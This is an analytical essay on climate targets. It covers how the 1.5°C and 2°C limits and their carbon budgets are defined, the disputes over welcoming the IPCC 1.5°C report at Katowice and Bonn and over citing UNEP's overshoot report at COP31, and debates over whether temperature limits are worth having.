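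## What staying below a limit means: baselines, probabilities and carbon budgets

Anyone who compares pledges with the Paris goal has to decide what counts as staying below 1.5°C or 2°C. The Agreement does not specify what baseline to measure warming from, how many years to average over, or how likely success has to be. Scientists have settled these questions by convention, and their choices affect how much carbon dioxide the world can still emit.

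### The starting point

The Agreement measures warming from "pre-industrial levels". It does not define that temperature or the period it refers to, as *Climate Change, Health and Existential Risks to Civilization* points out, though most experts take the period to be the late 18th or the 19th century. The IPCC uses the average temperature for 1850 to 1900 as a stand-in, although people had already been burning large amounts of coal for decades by then. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026), an annual update of the IPCC's main figures, says that the world had probably warmed a little between 1750 and 1850.

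Suppose early warming came to 0.1°C. A government that counted from 1750 would add 0.1°C to every current reading, which would bring the world closer to 1.5°C on paper without increasing the harm to reefs. The choice of baseline causes no problem as long as the limit and the research on harm use the same one, but the early arguments for 2°C measured warming from different starting points.

### One hot year

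Forster and colleagues estimate that the world was 1.51°C (±0.13°C) warmer in 2024 than in 1850 to 1900. Several organisations announced that it was the first calendar year above 1.5°C.

The warmth of 2024 did not breach the Paris goal, which concerns long-term warming caused by people. At COP27 in 2022, governments clarified that the goal "is assessed over a period of decades" (quoted in Bevacqua, Schleussner and Zscheischler, 2025, *A year above 1.5 °C*). A single year also reflects natural swings such as El Niño, which temporarily warms parts of the tropical Pacific. Forster and colleagues estimate that 2024 was about 0.15°C warmer than human influence alone would have made it. The next year was cooler, and close to what they would expect from human influence.

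| Measure | Warming since 1850–1900 |
|---|---|
| The year 2024 | 1.51°C |
| The year 2025 | 1.39°C |
| Average for 2016 to 2025 | 1.26°C |
| Human-caused warming in 2025 | 1.37°C (likely range 1.1°C to 1.7°C) |

"Decades" is still vague. The IPCC averages over 20 years, while Hindustan Times' *1.5°C target out of bounds, overshoot likely in next few years* (2025) describes a lasting breach as one sustained for 20 to 30 years.

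### Learning of a crossing ten years late

A 20-year average smooths out natural swings, but it describes warming at the middle of the period, ten years ago. Human-caused warming is rising by about 0.27°C per decade. If that rate holds, warming will be nearly 1.8°C by the time the 20-year average reaches 1.5°C. People will also have emitted some 420 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in the ten years between crossing 1.5°C and confirming it.

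Richard Betts of the Met Office told the University of Exeter that this would mean "a decade of otherwise preventable delay". In 2023 he and other Met Office scientists proposed averaging the last ten years of measurements with a forecast for the next ten. By this method, warming was about 1.26°C that year, with a range of 1.13°C to 1.43°C.

Betts, Belcher and colleagues (2024) give a further reason for the proposal in *Approaching 1.5°C*. The IPCC's projections date the crossing of 1.5°C to the midpoint of a 20-year period. If governments measured current warming differently, the limit could seem to arrive earlier or later than projected only because the definition had changed. They also point out that the 2023 global stocktake in Dubai cited warming of about 1.1°C, the average for 2011 to 2020, which was already out of date.

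Half of Betts's measure is a forecast, so a government that disliked the result could dispute it. The estimate of human-caused warming in a single year needs no forecast, but scientists have to separate human from natural influences, and the likely range already includes 1.5°C. The Met Office publishes eight indicators side by side. Betts's method seems the best of them for promptly announcing that a limit has been crossed, because it matches the definition used in the research on harm.

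### What twelve hot months imply

Two papers in *Nature Climate Change* in February 2025 instead used the recent heat as evidence about the long-term average.

Bevacqua and colleagues examined lower levels of warming, from 0.6°C to 1.0°C. Each time, the first single year above the level fell within the first 20-year period whose average reached it. The same pattern held for 1.5°C in all 26 climate models under the scenario closest to current policies, and in about three-quarters of the simulations with very fast emissions cuts.

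The world has therefore most probably entered a 20-year period that will average 1.5°C. The crossing of the limit is dated to the midpoint of that period, so the world has not necessarily crossed it yet. A 20-year period that includes 2024 must start by 2024, so on this evidence the crossing should come by about 2034.

June 2024 was the twelfth month in a row at or above 1.5°C. In *Twelve months at 1.5 °C signals earlier than expected breach of Paris Agreement threshold*, Cannon (2025) compared the date of the first such run in each model simulation with the date when the 20-year average crossed 1.5°C. In most simulations, the average crossed first. Eos' *We're About to Reach the Paris Agreement Limit* puts the likelihood of this at 76 per cent. Axios' *Paris climate target nearer than thought as Earth heats faster* (2025) rounds this to about 80 per cent and reports it as the chance that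 the world has already breached the long-term limit.

That is probably too high. Cannon warns that the comparison is valid only if the real hot spell had the same causes as the simulated ones. The models did not include the 2020 shipping rules, which reduced pollution that reflects sunlight, or the 2022 Tonga eruption, which put water vapour into the upper atmosphere. Temperatures also fell in 2025, and Forster and colleagues expect human-caused warming to reach 1.5°C around 2030, which fits well with Bevacqua's result.

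A shorter averaging period could bring the announcement forward. In May 2026 the World Meteorological Organization estimated a 75 per cent chance that average warming for 2026 to 2030 will exceed 1.5°C, according to the Red Cross and Red Crescent's Climate Centre.

### Two chances in three

Researchers cannot say exactly how much warming a given emissions path will cause, so they label paths by their chance of staying below a limit. They usually call a path "below 2°C" if it has at least a 66 or 67 per cent chance, which leaves up to a one-in-three chance of exceeding the limit. The standard is looser for 1.5°C, where Eco-Business' *We're on track to exceed the 1.5˚C climate goal* reports that the IPCC's paths have a "better than 50 per cent chance", and even those may temporarily exceed 1.5°C by a tenth of a degree.

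The figure of 66 per cent matches the IPCC's vocabulary, in which "likely" means a chance of at least 66 per cent, "very likely" at least 90 and "virtually certain" at least 99. The IPCC meant these terms to describe how confident scientists are, not how much risk the world should run, but scenario studies have come to use "likely" as a standard for acceptable risk.

Governments have not chosen their own probability of staying below the limits. Bettis, Dietz and Silver (2016) write in *The risk of climate ruin* that politics has never made clear what chance of missing them would be acceptable. When the Dubai stocktake repeated the IPCC's finding that 1.5°C requires a 43 per cent cut in emissions by 2030, governments implicitly adopted the probability behind that finding, which is only slightly above 50 per cent. The EU made a similar unstated choice in 1996 when it paired 2°C with 550 ppm.

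Regulators in Britain and the European Union require insurers to hold enough capital to keep their chance of ruin in any one year to 1 in 200, and the largest reinsurers aim for something closer to 1 in 5,000. These odds are not directly comparable with the one-in-three chance of exceeding 2°C in the climate scenarios, because warming of 2.1°C would not ruin the world as insolvency ruins a firm. Bettis and colleagues reserve the word "ruin" for warming of 4°C or more, and still conclude that the world is running a greater risk than insurers do.

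### Working out the budget

The chosen probability determines how much carbon dioxide the world can still emit. Long-term warming from carbon dioxide is roughly proportional to the total that people have ever emitted. The IPCC's best estimate is 0.45°C of warming for every 1,000 billion tonnes, with a likely range of 0.27°C to 0.63°C. A temperature limit therefore implies a limit on total emissions, and the amount that can still be emitted within that limit is the remaining carbon budget.

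Forster and colleagues calculate the budget for an even chance of 1.5°C from the start of 2026:

1. Average human-caused warming for 2016 to 2025 was 1.24°C, which leaves 0.26°C.
2. Other pollutants will add about 0.10°C, which leaves 0.16°C for carbon dioxide.
3. At 0.45°C per 1,000 billion tonnes, 0.16°C corresponds to about 356 billion tonnes.
4. People emitted 213 billion tonnes between the middle and the end of that decade, and effects such as thawing permafrost take up another 7 billion.

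About 136 billion tonnes remain, close to the published figure of 130 billion. The probabilities come from uncertainty about how much warming emissions cause. The same calculation leaves about 34 billion tonnes if 1,000 billion tonnes cause 0.63°C of warming, and about 373 billion if they cause 0.27°C. For a better chance of staying below the limit, governments have to plan for a climate that responds more strongly and accept a smaller budget.

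The table compares the IPCC's 2021 budgets with the 2026 update, in billions of tonnes of carbon dioxide:

| Chance of staying below the limit | 1.5°C, from 2020 | 2°C, from 2020 | 1.5°C, from 2026 | 2°C, from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 1,350 | 130 | 1,050 |
| 67% | 400 | 1,150 | 80 | 860 |
| 83% | 300 | 900 | 30 | 690 |
| 90% | not given | not given | 10 | 600 |

The world emits about 42 billion tonnes a year. At that rate, the budget for an even chance of staying below 2°C would last 25 years, compared with about 20 years for a 67 per cent chance and 14 years for a 90 per cent chance. The budget for 1.5°C would last about three years for an even chance and three months for a 90 per cent chance.

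Requiring a higher probability of staying below a temperature limit reduces the carbon budget, as lowering the limit does. In the 2026 update, a 67 per cent chance of staying below 2°C allows 860 billion tonnes, the same as an even chance of staying below 1.9°C. A 90 per cent chance of staying below 2°C would be equivalent to an even chance of staying below about 1.75°C. Governments could therefore make the 2°C limit considerably stricter by requiring a higher probability of meeting it. Specifying a probability would also be one way to define "well below 2°C".

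### How firm the budget is

UNEP's *Limiting Overshoot*, published in September 2026, is mainly about how to bring warming back down after it passes 1.5°C. It also gives a budget of about 130 billion tonnes for an even chance of staying below that limit, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *UNEP 1.5°C warming threshold to be exceeded within the next few years* (2026). The figure is the same as Forster and colleagues', so it is probably not an independent estimate. Health Policy Watch's *World Has Missed 1.5C Warming Target, UN Declares* quotes Debra Roberts, one of the report's lead authors, as saying that exceeding 1.5°C is "now unavoidable". An even chance would in principle remain if emissions fell to zero within the budget, but nobody expects them to fall that fast.

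Earlier budgets were much larger. In 2018 the IPCC gave 770 billion tonnes for a medium chance of 1.5°C and 570 billion for a 67 per cent chance, according to the World Economic Forum's *The world will exceed its "carbon budget" in 12 years* (2018). Emissions since then explain only part of the fall. The even-chance budget has shrunk by 370 billion tonnes since the IPCC's 2021 assessment, and emissions account for about 250 billion of that. Most of the rest, about 100 billion, is due to newer models that give a larger role to aerosols, polluting particles that reflect sunlight and hide some of the warming. As countries clean up their air, more of that warming will appear.

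The remaining 1.5°C budget is now smaller than several of the uncertainties around it. Forster and colleagues assume that the world roughly halves its methane emissions between 2020 and 2050. Larger or smaller cuts in methane and other pollutants could change the budget by about 200 billion tonnes in either direction. Shifting the baseline by 0.1°C, as in the example of 1750, would change it by about 220 billion tonnes if the limit stayed at 1.5°C.

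The percentages in the table are also incomplete, because they cover only uncertainty about how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide in the short run. When Forster and colleagues include other uncertainties, such as delayed warming from past emissions, the budgets for a high chance of staying below the lowest limits become negative, so the world may already have emitted too much for a 90 per cent chance of staying below 1.5°C. Bettis and colleagues reproduce a study in which the chance of exceeding 2°C, for the same total emissions, ranged from 34 to 80 per cent depending on the model's assumptions.

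### From a temperature to a chance of harm

The climate limits cap global temperature, which scientists can measure, whereas an insurance regulator's rule caps the probability of the harm itself. Under the climate limits, the probability of a particular harm has to be estimated separately.

Take an ice sheet with a 10 per cent chance of collapse if warming stays below 2°C and a 40 per cent chance if it does not. (These figures are invented, and the real ones are very uncertain.) The overall chance of collapse depends on the odds of staying below the limit:

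| Chance of staying below 2°C | Overall chance of collapse |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 × 10% + 0.50 × 40% = 25% |
| 67% | 0.67 × 10% + 0.33 × 40% = about 20% |
| 90% | 0.90 × 10% + 0.10 × 40% = 13% |

A government could defend any of these rows as a policy for staying below 2°C. Governments agreed on the temperature but not on whether a 25, 20 or 13 per cent chance of losing the ice sheet was tolerable.

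## Whose science counts: the 1.5°C report and the dispute over welcoming it

Governments wrote 1.5°C into the Paris Agreement in December 2015, before they had a full scientific assessment of it. The accompanying decision invited the IPCC to report in 2018 on the effects of 1.5°C of warming and on the emissions paths that would limit warming to that level. Usually, scientists first describe the harm at several levels of warming, and governments then choose among them.

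The reversal had a political reason. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 17–27 June 2019* (2019), parties allowed 1.5°C into the treaty in exchange for a scientific review of whether it was feasible. Some took comfort in believing that the science could not yet distinguish 1.5°C from 2°C, or that the cost would prove too high. They apparently expected the report to weaken the case for 1.5°C.

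Ayman Shasly, a Saudi negotiator who was in the room, gave a different account to Hickman (2018), in *The Carbon Brief Interview*. He said the small island states asked why the Convention's secretariat had compared countries' pledges only with 2°C. Shasly's side answered that there was no research on 1.5°C, and the islands proposed asking the IPCC for some. He objected that "now we are governments telling science what to do".

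### Whether scientists should have agreed

Some scientists also had doubts. In *The climate research agenda after Paris*, Hulme (2016) questioned whether the new goal should change what researchers did. He warned them not to be "naively" drawn into new rounds of studies in the hope of changing politics (quoted in Climate Home News). He thought their limited time would be better spent on research that helps people make practical decisions, and on more flexible ways for scientists and policymakers to work together.

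Livingston and Rummukainen, in *Taking science by surprise*, use the report to examine the IPCC's role in organising research, which earlier studies of the panel had mostly neglected. There was little published work on 1.5°C for the panel to assess, so the request for a report created demand for new studies on a deadline, with an obvious risk that the work would be hurried. By September 2016, people expected the report to settle how the impacts at 1.5°C and 2°C compared, how fast the world economy would have to stop emitting carbon, and whether either limit was feasible (Pidcock, 2016, *Scientists*).

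The case for accepting was stronger. Governments were going to argue about 1.5°C whether or not anyone studied it. Refusing would also have been a political act, because it would have left 2°C as the only limit with much evidence behind it. Governments chose only the question, and the findings disappointed those that had hoped to see 1.5°C shown to be pointless or ruinous.

### What the report found

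Ninety-one authors from 40 countries wrote the report for the IPCC. They cited more than 6,000 works and received 42,001 comments from experts and governments, according to IISD's *IPCC Special Report* (2018). In the first week of October 2018, delegates met in Incheon, South Korea, to approve the summary. They reviewed it in plenary and discussed some paragraphs, figures and definitions in smaller groups, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 1–6 October 2018* (2018).

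The table gives some of the main findings. The heat comparison comes from Dawn's *World will overshoot 1.5°C climate goal, UN says*, the sea-level comparison from The Spinoff's *Today marks the end of magical thinking on climate change*, and the cuts from The Daily Star's *COP24*.

| | At 1.5°C | At 2°C |
|---|---|---|
| Coral reefs lost | 70 to 90 per cent | More than 99 per cent |
| People exposed to extreme heat | Less than half the share at 2°C | More than double the share at 1.5°C |
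| Sea-level rise this century | About 10 cm less | About 10 cm more |
| Cut in carbon dioxide emissions needed by 2030 | About 45 per cent | About 25 per cent |

At least a tenth of coral reefs would survive 1.5°C of warming, but almost none would survive 2°C. Sea level would be 10 centimetres higher at 2°C than at 1.5°C, and over many centuries the difference would grow to more than a metre.

To limit warming to 1.5°C, the world would also have to reach net zero around 2050, removing as much carbon dioxide from the air as it still emits. Piers Forster, a lead author of the chapter on emissions paths, called the goal "barely feasible" in the University of Leeds' *The most policy relevant, solution focussed report on climate change yet*. He added that the window of opportunity halved with every year of delay.

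### Balancing the budget with removals

Even a "barely feasible" 1.5°C limit depended on removing carbon dioxide from the air and storing it, by planting trees or with machines that hardly existed at any scale.

The carbon budget shows why modellers turned to carbon removal. In 2018 the IPCC estimated that the world could emit another 570 billion tonnes of CO2 and still have a 67 per cent chance of staying below 1.5°C. Emissions were then about 42 billion tonnes a year. If they fell in a straight line to zero between 2018 and 2050, they would total 42 × 32 ÷ 2, or 672 billion tonnes, about 100 billion over the budget. A modeller can close the gap by assuming either faster cuts or the removal of 100 billion tonnes later in the century. If the model relies on later removal, warming may overshoot the limit for a few decades.

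The emissions are certain, but the removals are only assumed. If the machines are never built, the extra 100 billion tonnes will stay in the air, and people who had no part in the decision will live with the result. Carbon Brief's *Experts* quotes Nebojsa Nakicenovic's long-standing concern about whether removals can lower the temperature, even after the world reaches net zero.

Peters (2016) raised a different problem. If temperatures can peak and then decline, nobody may know for many decades whether the world has kept to the limit. A government can therefore approve a new coal plant and still claim to be on a path to 1.5°C, and it will have left office long before anyone can prove the claim wrong.

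In the IPCC's defence, it was asked what limiting warming to 1.5°C would take, and it reported that this would require removals as well as very fast emissions cuts. Telling governments that a path depends on removals is different from advising them to rely on it. But politicians rarely read a model's assumptions, and a goal is easier to keep when a model makes it look attainable.

Shasly also thought the report made the goal look too easy. He said it gave a "rosy picture" of the opportunities and left out the costs, especially for developing countries. The critics of removals had concluded from the same complaint that emissions should be cut faster, but he concluded that rich countries should leave other countries more room to emit.

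### Katowice, December 2018

Two months after Incheon, governments met for COP24 in Katowice, Poland. Their scientific advisory body held its closing session on 8 December, and REDD-Monitor's *A storm in a Katowice tea cup* (2018) transcribes it at length. The chair, Paul Watkinson of France, had proposed a text that "noted" the report and "welcomed the efforts" of the experts who wrote it.

1. The Maldives, speaking for AOSIS, asked for the body to welcome the report itself. Governments had requested it, the delegate pointed out, and had already accepted it in Incheon.
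2. The least developed countries, a group of Latin American states, Norway, South Korea and others agreed. Rueanna Haynes, by then a delegate for Saint Kitts and Nevis, told AFP that more than 100 countries supported the change.
3. The United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait wanted to keep "noted". The Saudi delegate argued that AOSIS had made a counter-proposal without actually objecting to the chair's text, and demanded to hear an objection.
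4. Saint Kitts and Nevis objected, to applause.
5. Watkinson stopped the meeting, and delegates huddled in front of the stage for over an hour. He came back with a text that dropped the sentence noting the report, kept the welcome for the experts' efforts and moved the report's title into a footnote to that welcome.
6. The European Union, the Latin American group, the Maldives and Ethiopia rejected this as too weak. With no consensus, the item passed automatically to the next session.

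The press blamed the four oil producers. Shasly replied that the four had been ready to adopt the text on the table and that the islands had stopped it. He was right about the procedure, since the last refusals came from countries that wanted a stronger text. But the islands were only asking for the text to "welcome" a report that every government had accepted in October, so it is reasonable to put most of the blame on the four.

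A few days later, the COP agreed on wording that avoided the dispute. Its decision, printed in UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties on its twenty-fourth session* (2019), "welcomes the timely completion" of the report. Both sides could accept this because it did not require governments to endorse the report's findings. In the same decision, the COP thanks the scientists for a report "reflecting the best available science" and invites governments to use it. C2ES (2018) points out that negotiators had removed language summarising the findings.

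### Bonn, June 2019

The COP had told the advisory body to consider the report at its next session, in Bonn. Third World Network's *Controversy over the IPCC’s 1.5°C Special Report (SR1.5)* describes a "gentlemen's agreement" that Watkinson arranged beforehand, under which governments would discuss the substance and the item would close at the end of the session whatever happened.

Saudi Arabia spent much of the discussion listing gaps in the report, many of which the report itself had identified. AOSIS thanked the Saudis for this and said the gaps were a reason to hold more discussions. By 26 June there was a draft with something for each side, reproduced in UNFCCC's *Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change Special Report on Global Warming of 1.5°C* (2019). The European Union then proposed a shorter version of the second half, which listed the gaps. Saudi Arabia refused to look at a text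 it had not helped to write, India called the proposal a "bolt from the blue", and time ran out.

The next day Watkinson proposed five short paragraphs. AOSIS resisted but eventually went along with an amended version:

| | Draft of 26 June | Final text of 27 June |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the report | "Best available science" | "Best available science" |
| Emissions in 2030 compatible with 1.5°C | 25 to 30 billion tonnes | Nothing |
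| Weaknesses | "Risks and uncertainties" in the methods, and gaps in knowledge | Nothing specific |
| Removals | A call to study paths that do not rely heavily on them before mid-century | Nothing |
| Further work | Two workshops | None |

The most important loss was the emissions figure, which is roughly half of what the world emitted in 2025. Anyone could have compared it with the pledges. IDDRI, a French research institute, says that Saudi Arabia and Iran worked to keep the conclusions procedural and avoid any link with the new pledges due in 2020. But Saudi Arabia also lost the paragraphs it cared about most.

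### Why one verb mattered

In UN documents, "noting" a report acknowledges that it exists, while "welcoming" it suggests approval. Scientific American's *U.S. Stands with Russia and Saudi Arabia against Climate Science* quotes a State Department spokesman as saying that to welcome the report "would denote endorsement". Shasly said welcoming it would give "legitimacy" to an incomplete piece of science.

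If the COP had welcomed the report and repeated its main numbers, a government that then pledged a 10 per cent cut would have had to explain why it had approved a report calling for 45 per cent. If the COP had only noted the report, that government could have said it had never accepted the figure. The choice of verb could also have had legal weight, because the International Court of Justice later used COP decisions to interpret the Paris Agreement. Delegates in Katowice could not have known this would happen, though a cautious lawyer might have worried about the possibility.

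ECIU's *COP24*, from a British think tank, says the Saudis refused to welcome the report because they knew the science was right. This is a guess about motives, and the refusal can be explained without it, since a report that calls for nearly halving emissions in 12 years is unwelcome to an oil exporter whether it is right or wrong.

REDD-Monitor asked whether any of this would make a difference to the climate. In the short run it probably made very little. Earth Negotiations Bulletin found that countries were using the report in their national policies anyway, and one delegate said 1.5°C had become "the symbol that defines real climate ambition". The four countries had delayed the number by a few years, but by 2023 a similar IPCC figure, the 43 per cent cut, was in the Dubai stocktake.

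### A report that governments had not approved

In Antalya in November 2026, governments argued about whether they could cite UNEP's *Limiting Overshoot*, a report on how to limit the size and duration of warming beyond 1.5°C. According to UA.News' *Scientists defend UN report on 1.5°C overshoot at COP31*, 44 experts worked on the report for a year and another 44 people reviewed it, but governments did not review it.

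In closed consultations, the Arab Group said the report had not been peer reviewed. The Like-Minded Developing Countries wanted the final decision to leave out any report prepared outside the UN climate process. A list of negotiating priorities published on 12 November included a call to reject "grey literature", meaning work published outside academic journals. The Straits Times' *Nations grapple with loss of 1.5 deg C target* (2026) presents this as a possible criticism of UNEP.

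The first objection seems to be wrong. Debra Roberts, one of the report's coordinators and a former co-chair of an IPCC working group, said the report had gone through internal review, external peer review and an assessment by UNEP. The authors added that the IPCC regularly uses grey literature, such as UNEP's annual gap reports, and that COP decisions sometimes mention such literature.

The other objection, that governments had not reviewed the report, is more serious, and Roberts accepted that they had not. A government may fairly refuse to endorse findings it had no chance to question, but that is a weak reason for forbidding a decision to mention the report. The cover decision then failed for other reasons, so the question of the source was never settled.

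### What approval buys

The 2018 report shows that government approval can protect a scientific report from objections to how it was produced. Saudi Arabia could complain about gaps, but it could not say that nobody had reviewed the report or that the country had been shut out. Twice within a year, it joined a consensus that called the report the best available science. UNEP's document lacked this protection, so opponents could attack it without discussing its contents.

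Approval also gives every government some control over the wording. Shasly told Hickman that when he asked in Incheon why a figure in the summary treated land and oceans together, the authors offered to split them and then took the oceans out. He meant this as evidence that the figure was weak science, but it also shows how much one delegate can change. His government still wouldn't welcome the report, so approval produced less goodwill than its defenders might hope.

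It would be better for scientists to publish on their own authority and for governments to decide afterwards what to endorse. The expert dialogue of 2013 to 2015 came close to this, and governments that had questioned its experts could not easily dismiss the findings as an outsider's opinion. UNEP's report might have met less resistance in Antalya if delegates had first been able to question the experts behind it.

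Control over timing may matter even more than control over wording. Most governments want the IPCC to finish the main reports of its next assessment before the global stocktake in November 2028. Saudi Arabia, India and Russia oppose this timetable, saying it leaves too little time for scientists and officials from developing countries to take part. The concern is fair, and Shasly raised a similar one in 2018, when he said that good assessments take seven to ten years. But if governments may cite only the science they have approved, and a few of them can delay the reports, the stocktake will have to rely on an assessment that is already out of date.

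## Whether an unattainable or ill-chosen limit is worth having

Governments have had a formal temperature limit since 2010, but their current policies would take the world past both 1.5°C and 2°C. The limits may still be useful, depending on what they are for.

People set targets for different reasons. Some targets are meant to be met, such as a railway timetable, which should be revised if the trains are always late. Others direct effort. Sweden's goal of no road deaths helps engineers decide where to put crash barriers, even though people still die on the roads every year. Others declare that something is wrong, such as a ban on torture, which nobody proposes to relax even though governments break it all the time. The climate limits serve each of these purposes to some extent, and most criticisms of them undermine one purpose more than the others.

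### Pretending to act

In October 2014 the political scientist David Victor and Charles Kennel, a former director of the Scripps Institution of Oceanography, urged governments in *Nature* to drop the 2°C limit. They thought it was unattainable, and Victor told National Geographic that it was increasingly "a combination of fantasy and irrelevance". UC San Diego's *‘Ditch the 2° C Warming Goal’* quotes them as writing that the limit had "allowed politicians to pretend that they are organizing for action" while most had done little. They thought this pretence had also let governments neglect adaptation.

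Oliver Geden, a German policy researcher, argues that politicians treat what they say, decide and do as separate products for separate audiences. A bold promise about the end of the century pleases campaigners without requiring action this year, so in climate policy the target becomes "a substitute for action" (Geden, 2016). For example, Clark (2026) reports in *Earth has surpassed global warming targets* that while the Turkish president of COP31 warned of irreversible damage, Turkey's head of state was online welcoming the discovery of two new oilfields.

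Geden also blames researchers. In the Kleinman Center's *Targeting Net Zero Emissions*, he describes how modellers made the limits still look achievable as emissions rose. They assumed faster cuts, a temporary overshoot and the removal of up to 800 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide this century, about 20 times what the world emits in a year. As a result, there always seemed to be a little time left to meet the limits.

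The physicist Stefan Rahmstorf (2014), in *Limiting global warming to 2 °C*, replied that Victor and Kennel had presented a pessimistic political opinion as if it were a fact about physics or economics. He cited the IPCC's median estimate that holding warming to 2°C would slow the growth of consumption by 0.06 percentage points a year, for example from 2 per cent to 1.94 per cent. Consumption in 2100 would then be about 5 per cent lower than otherwise, before counting any benefit from avoided damage. People would reach the living standards otherwise expected in 2100 in 2102 or 2103.

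Victor, who had helped write the IPCC summary that contains this figure, responded in *Getting Over the 2 Degree Limit on Global Warming* (The New York Times, 2014). The 0.06 came from only 14 model runs, which assumed that all countries would cooperate almost at once and that every technology would work. Many relied on a kind of power station nobody had built, which would burn plants and bury the carbon dioxide. He wrote that more realistic assumptions raised the cost up to threefold, and probably further. Some models produced no scenario that met the limit.

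If the growth penalty tripled, consumption in 2100 would be about 14 per cent lower and the delay would be nearly eight years. That would be expensive but not impossible, so Rahmstorf's distinction holds even if his number is wrong. In *Why the right climate target was agreed in Paris*, Schellnhuber, Rahmstorf and Winkelmann (2016), all at the Potsdam Institute, complained that the critics had never backed their "impossibility hypothesis" with calculations. They also suggested, as an "educated speculation", that fossil fuels might collapse once renewables passed 15 to 20 per cent of the market. That collapse has not happened yet, though Clark reports that fossil fuel emissions are expected to fall by 0.4 per cent in 2026, helped by solar power and electric cars but also by high oil and gas prices after a war in Iran.

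The critics were right about 1.5°C, which Geden called unrealistic in 2016. Governments no longer expect to stay under it. The 2°C limit is also in serious doubt, but at current emissions the carbon budget for an even chance of meeting it would last another 25 years, so nobody can yet call it physically impossible.

The charge of pretence is harder to prove. Victor and Kennel showed that governments did little while they had a limit, but not that the limit caused their inaction. The same governments had done little when their only goal was to avoid "dangerous" interference. According to The New York Times, the journalist David Roberts defended 2°C as a marker for measuring governmental failure. Governments can be called hypocrites only because they publicly accepted the limit, and dropping it would remove the hypocrisy without cutting any emissions.

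### Temperature as the wrong quantity

Victor and Kennel also objected that no minister controls the Earth's average temperature, which would be a problem even if the limit were achievable. The temperature responds slowly to policy, and in 2014 it seemed to have stopped rising after 1998. Kennel said that when diplomats negotiate a temperature goal, "they do not know what they are signing up to".

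The two men proposed tracking several vital signs, as a doctor does, including ocean heat, Arctic temperatures, greenhouse gas concentrations and an index of extreme weather. The oceans absorb 93 per cent of the excess heat. Victor pointed out that central bankers do not set interest rates by a single indicator. Experience with the UN's Millennium Development Goals, on matters such as poverty and health, also suggested to him that goals change behaviour when they come with indicators that respond to human effort within a few years.

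Rahmstorf had good answers about the particular indicators. The year 1998 was exceptionally hot because of El Niño, so counting from it made later warming look small. Annual temperatures usually stray only about 0.1°C from the trend, while an index of extreme weather would vary far more. Ocean heat is a poor measure of harm on land, and the deep ocean will go on absorbing heat for at least a thousand years. He later published a spoof news item set in 2027, in which world leaders replace 2°C with a limit in joules and congratulate themselves on its clarity. Temperatures since then have disproved the supposed stall in warming, with 2024 about 1.5°C above the pre-industrial average.

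The dispute is about where to put the uncertainty in the chain from emissions to harm. Setting a goal nearer the start of the chain brings it closer to what governments control but further from what people care about. Michael Oppenheimer observed that temperature is related "only probabilistically" to emissions, but that carbon dioxide concentrations are also related only probabilistically to impacts.

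Suppose governments had adopted a limit of 450 ppm because scientists thought that doubling carbon dioxide causes 3°C of warming, in which case 450 ppm leads to about 2.1°C. If a doubling actually caused 4°C, the same concentration would lead to 2.7°C, and governments would have to renegotiate the limit. With a temperature limit, they would keep the limit and revise the emissions path. This is a considerable advantage, given how hard it was to agree on any number.

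In *A scientific critique of the two-degree climate change target*, Knutti, Rogelj and colleagues compared temperature with other measures for a climate limit and preferred temperature, although they were otherwise sceptical of 2°C. Scientists have measured temperature for more than a century, it rises roughly in line with total carbon dioxide emissions, and people understand it. Records of ocean heat are short, and sea level would keep rising for thousands of years after temperatures stopped rising. To cover what temperature misses, the German council proposed a one-metre limit on sea level rise and a limit on ocean acidity alongside the 2°C limit.

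Geden's alternative is stronger than a basket of vital signs. He wants governments to aim for net zero emissions, because anyone can see whether a country's emissions are rising or falling. If every country has to reach net zero, a government that approves a new coal plant has to justify it. The target can also apply to a city or a shipping company, whereas the 2°C limit applies to humanity as a whole, which "diffuses responsibility", as he told Scientific American. A country that misses its date can still reach net zero later.

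But a date for net zero does not limit warming by itself. Two countries could each emit 100 million tonnes in 2025 and nothing in 2050. If one cut steadily, it would emit 1.25 billion tonnes over the period. If the other changed nothing until the final year, it would emit nearly twice as much and cause nearly twice as much warming. Governments need a temperature limit, or a carbon budget derived from one, to see why the second path is worse. Net zero dates can be unrealistic too. The draft cover decision at COP31, published by UNFCCC, referred to a call for developed countries to reach net zero by 2030, less than four years away.

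Geden would keep temperature limits to describe the world that governments want, and use net zero to judge what governments do. The Paris Agreement contains both, and using them this way seems right. A temperature limit is a good way to say how much harm is too much, even though it is a poor tool for directing a single ministry.

### A line across a slope

Knutti and colleagues found that no scientific assessment had ever shown 2°C to be the point at which a safe climate becomes dangerous, though many people believe it is. The number of very hot days, for instance, rises about sixfold with 1°C of warming and more than twentyfold with 2°C. Most of the damage from heat rises with it, but there is no abrupt change at 2°C. Even Hans Joachim Schellnhuber, a leading promoter of the limit, called it "clearly a political goal" in 2010 and said the world would not end right away if warming went further.

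A single limit can mislead people. Governments may feel entitled to relax while warming is below it, which was the expert dialogue's objection to the guardrail, and people may give up once warming exceeds it. Geden argues that a temperature limit can only be met or missed, so evidence that the world will miss it could demoralise everyone who was trying to meet it. In 2019 he joined Shinichiro Asayama, Mike Hulme and others in criticising the use of the IPCC's 1.5°C report to set a deadline, as in the slogan that the world had 12 years left. When a deadline passes and life continues as before, people may conclude that the warning was false or that it is too late to act.

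Defenders of the limit mostly accept the description but deny that it matters. Haigh, a climate scientist at Imperial College London, agreed that there is no precise point at which everything becomes unbearable, but thought a clear number was worth having. Speed limits are similar, since there is no exact speed at which driving becomes dangerous.

Schellnhuber and his two colleagues go further and argue that the number isn't purely a convention. They collected estimates of the temperatures at which parts of the climate system, such as the Greenland ice sheet, coral reefs and Alpine glaciers, might change abruptly or irreversibly. Several of these ranges overlap the Paris range, and most of the others lie higher, which supports a limit somewhere near the Paris range. But each estimate is a broad band, so together they suggest that risk rises gradually with some abrupt jumps, and nobody knows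 exactly at what temperatures those jumps occur. Schellnhuber and his colleagues say that a 2°C strategy is "not a safe bet".

Knutti and colleagues offer the most practical reply, which is that governments need to make much the same decisions now whether the limit is 1.5°C or 2°C, so "we need to agree how to start, not where to end". This was truer in 2015, when both limits still seemed attainable, but it remains a sensible argument against spending another decade choosing a number.

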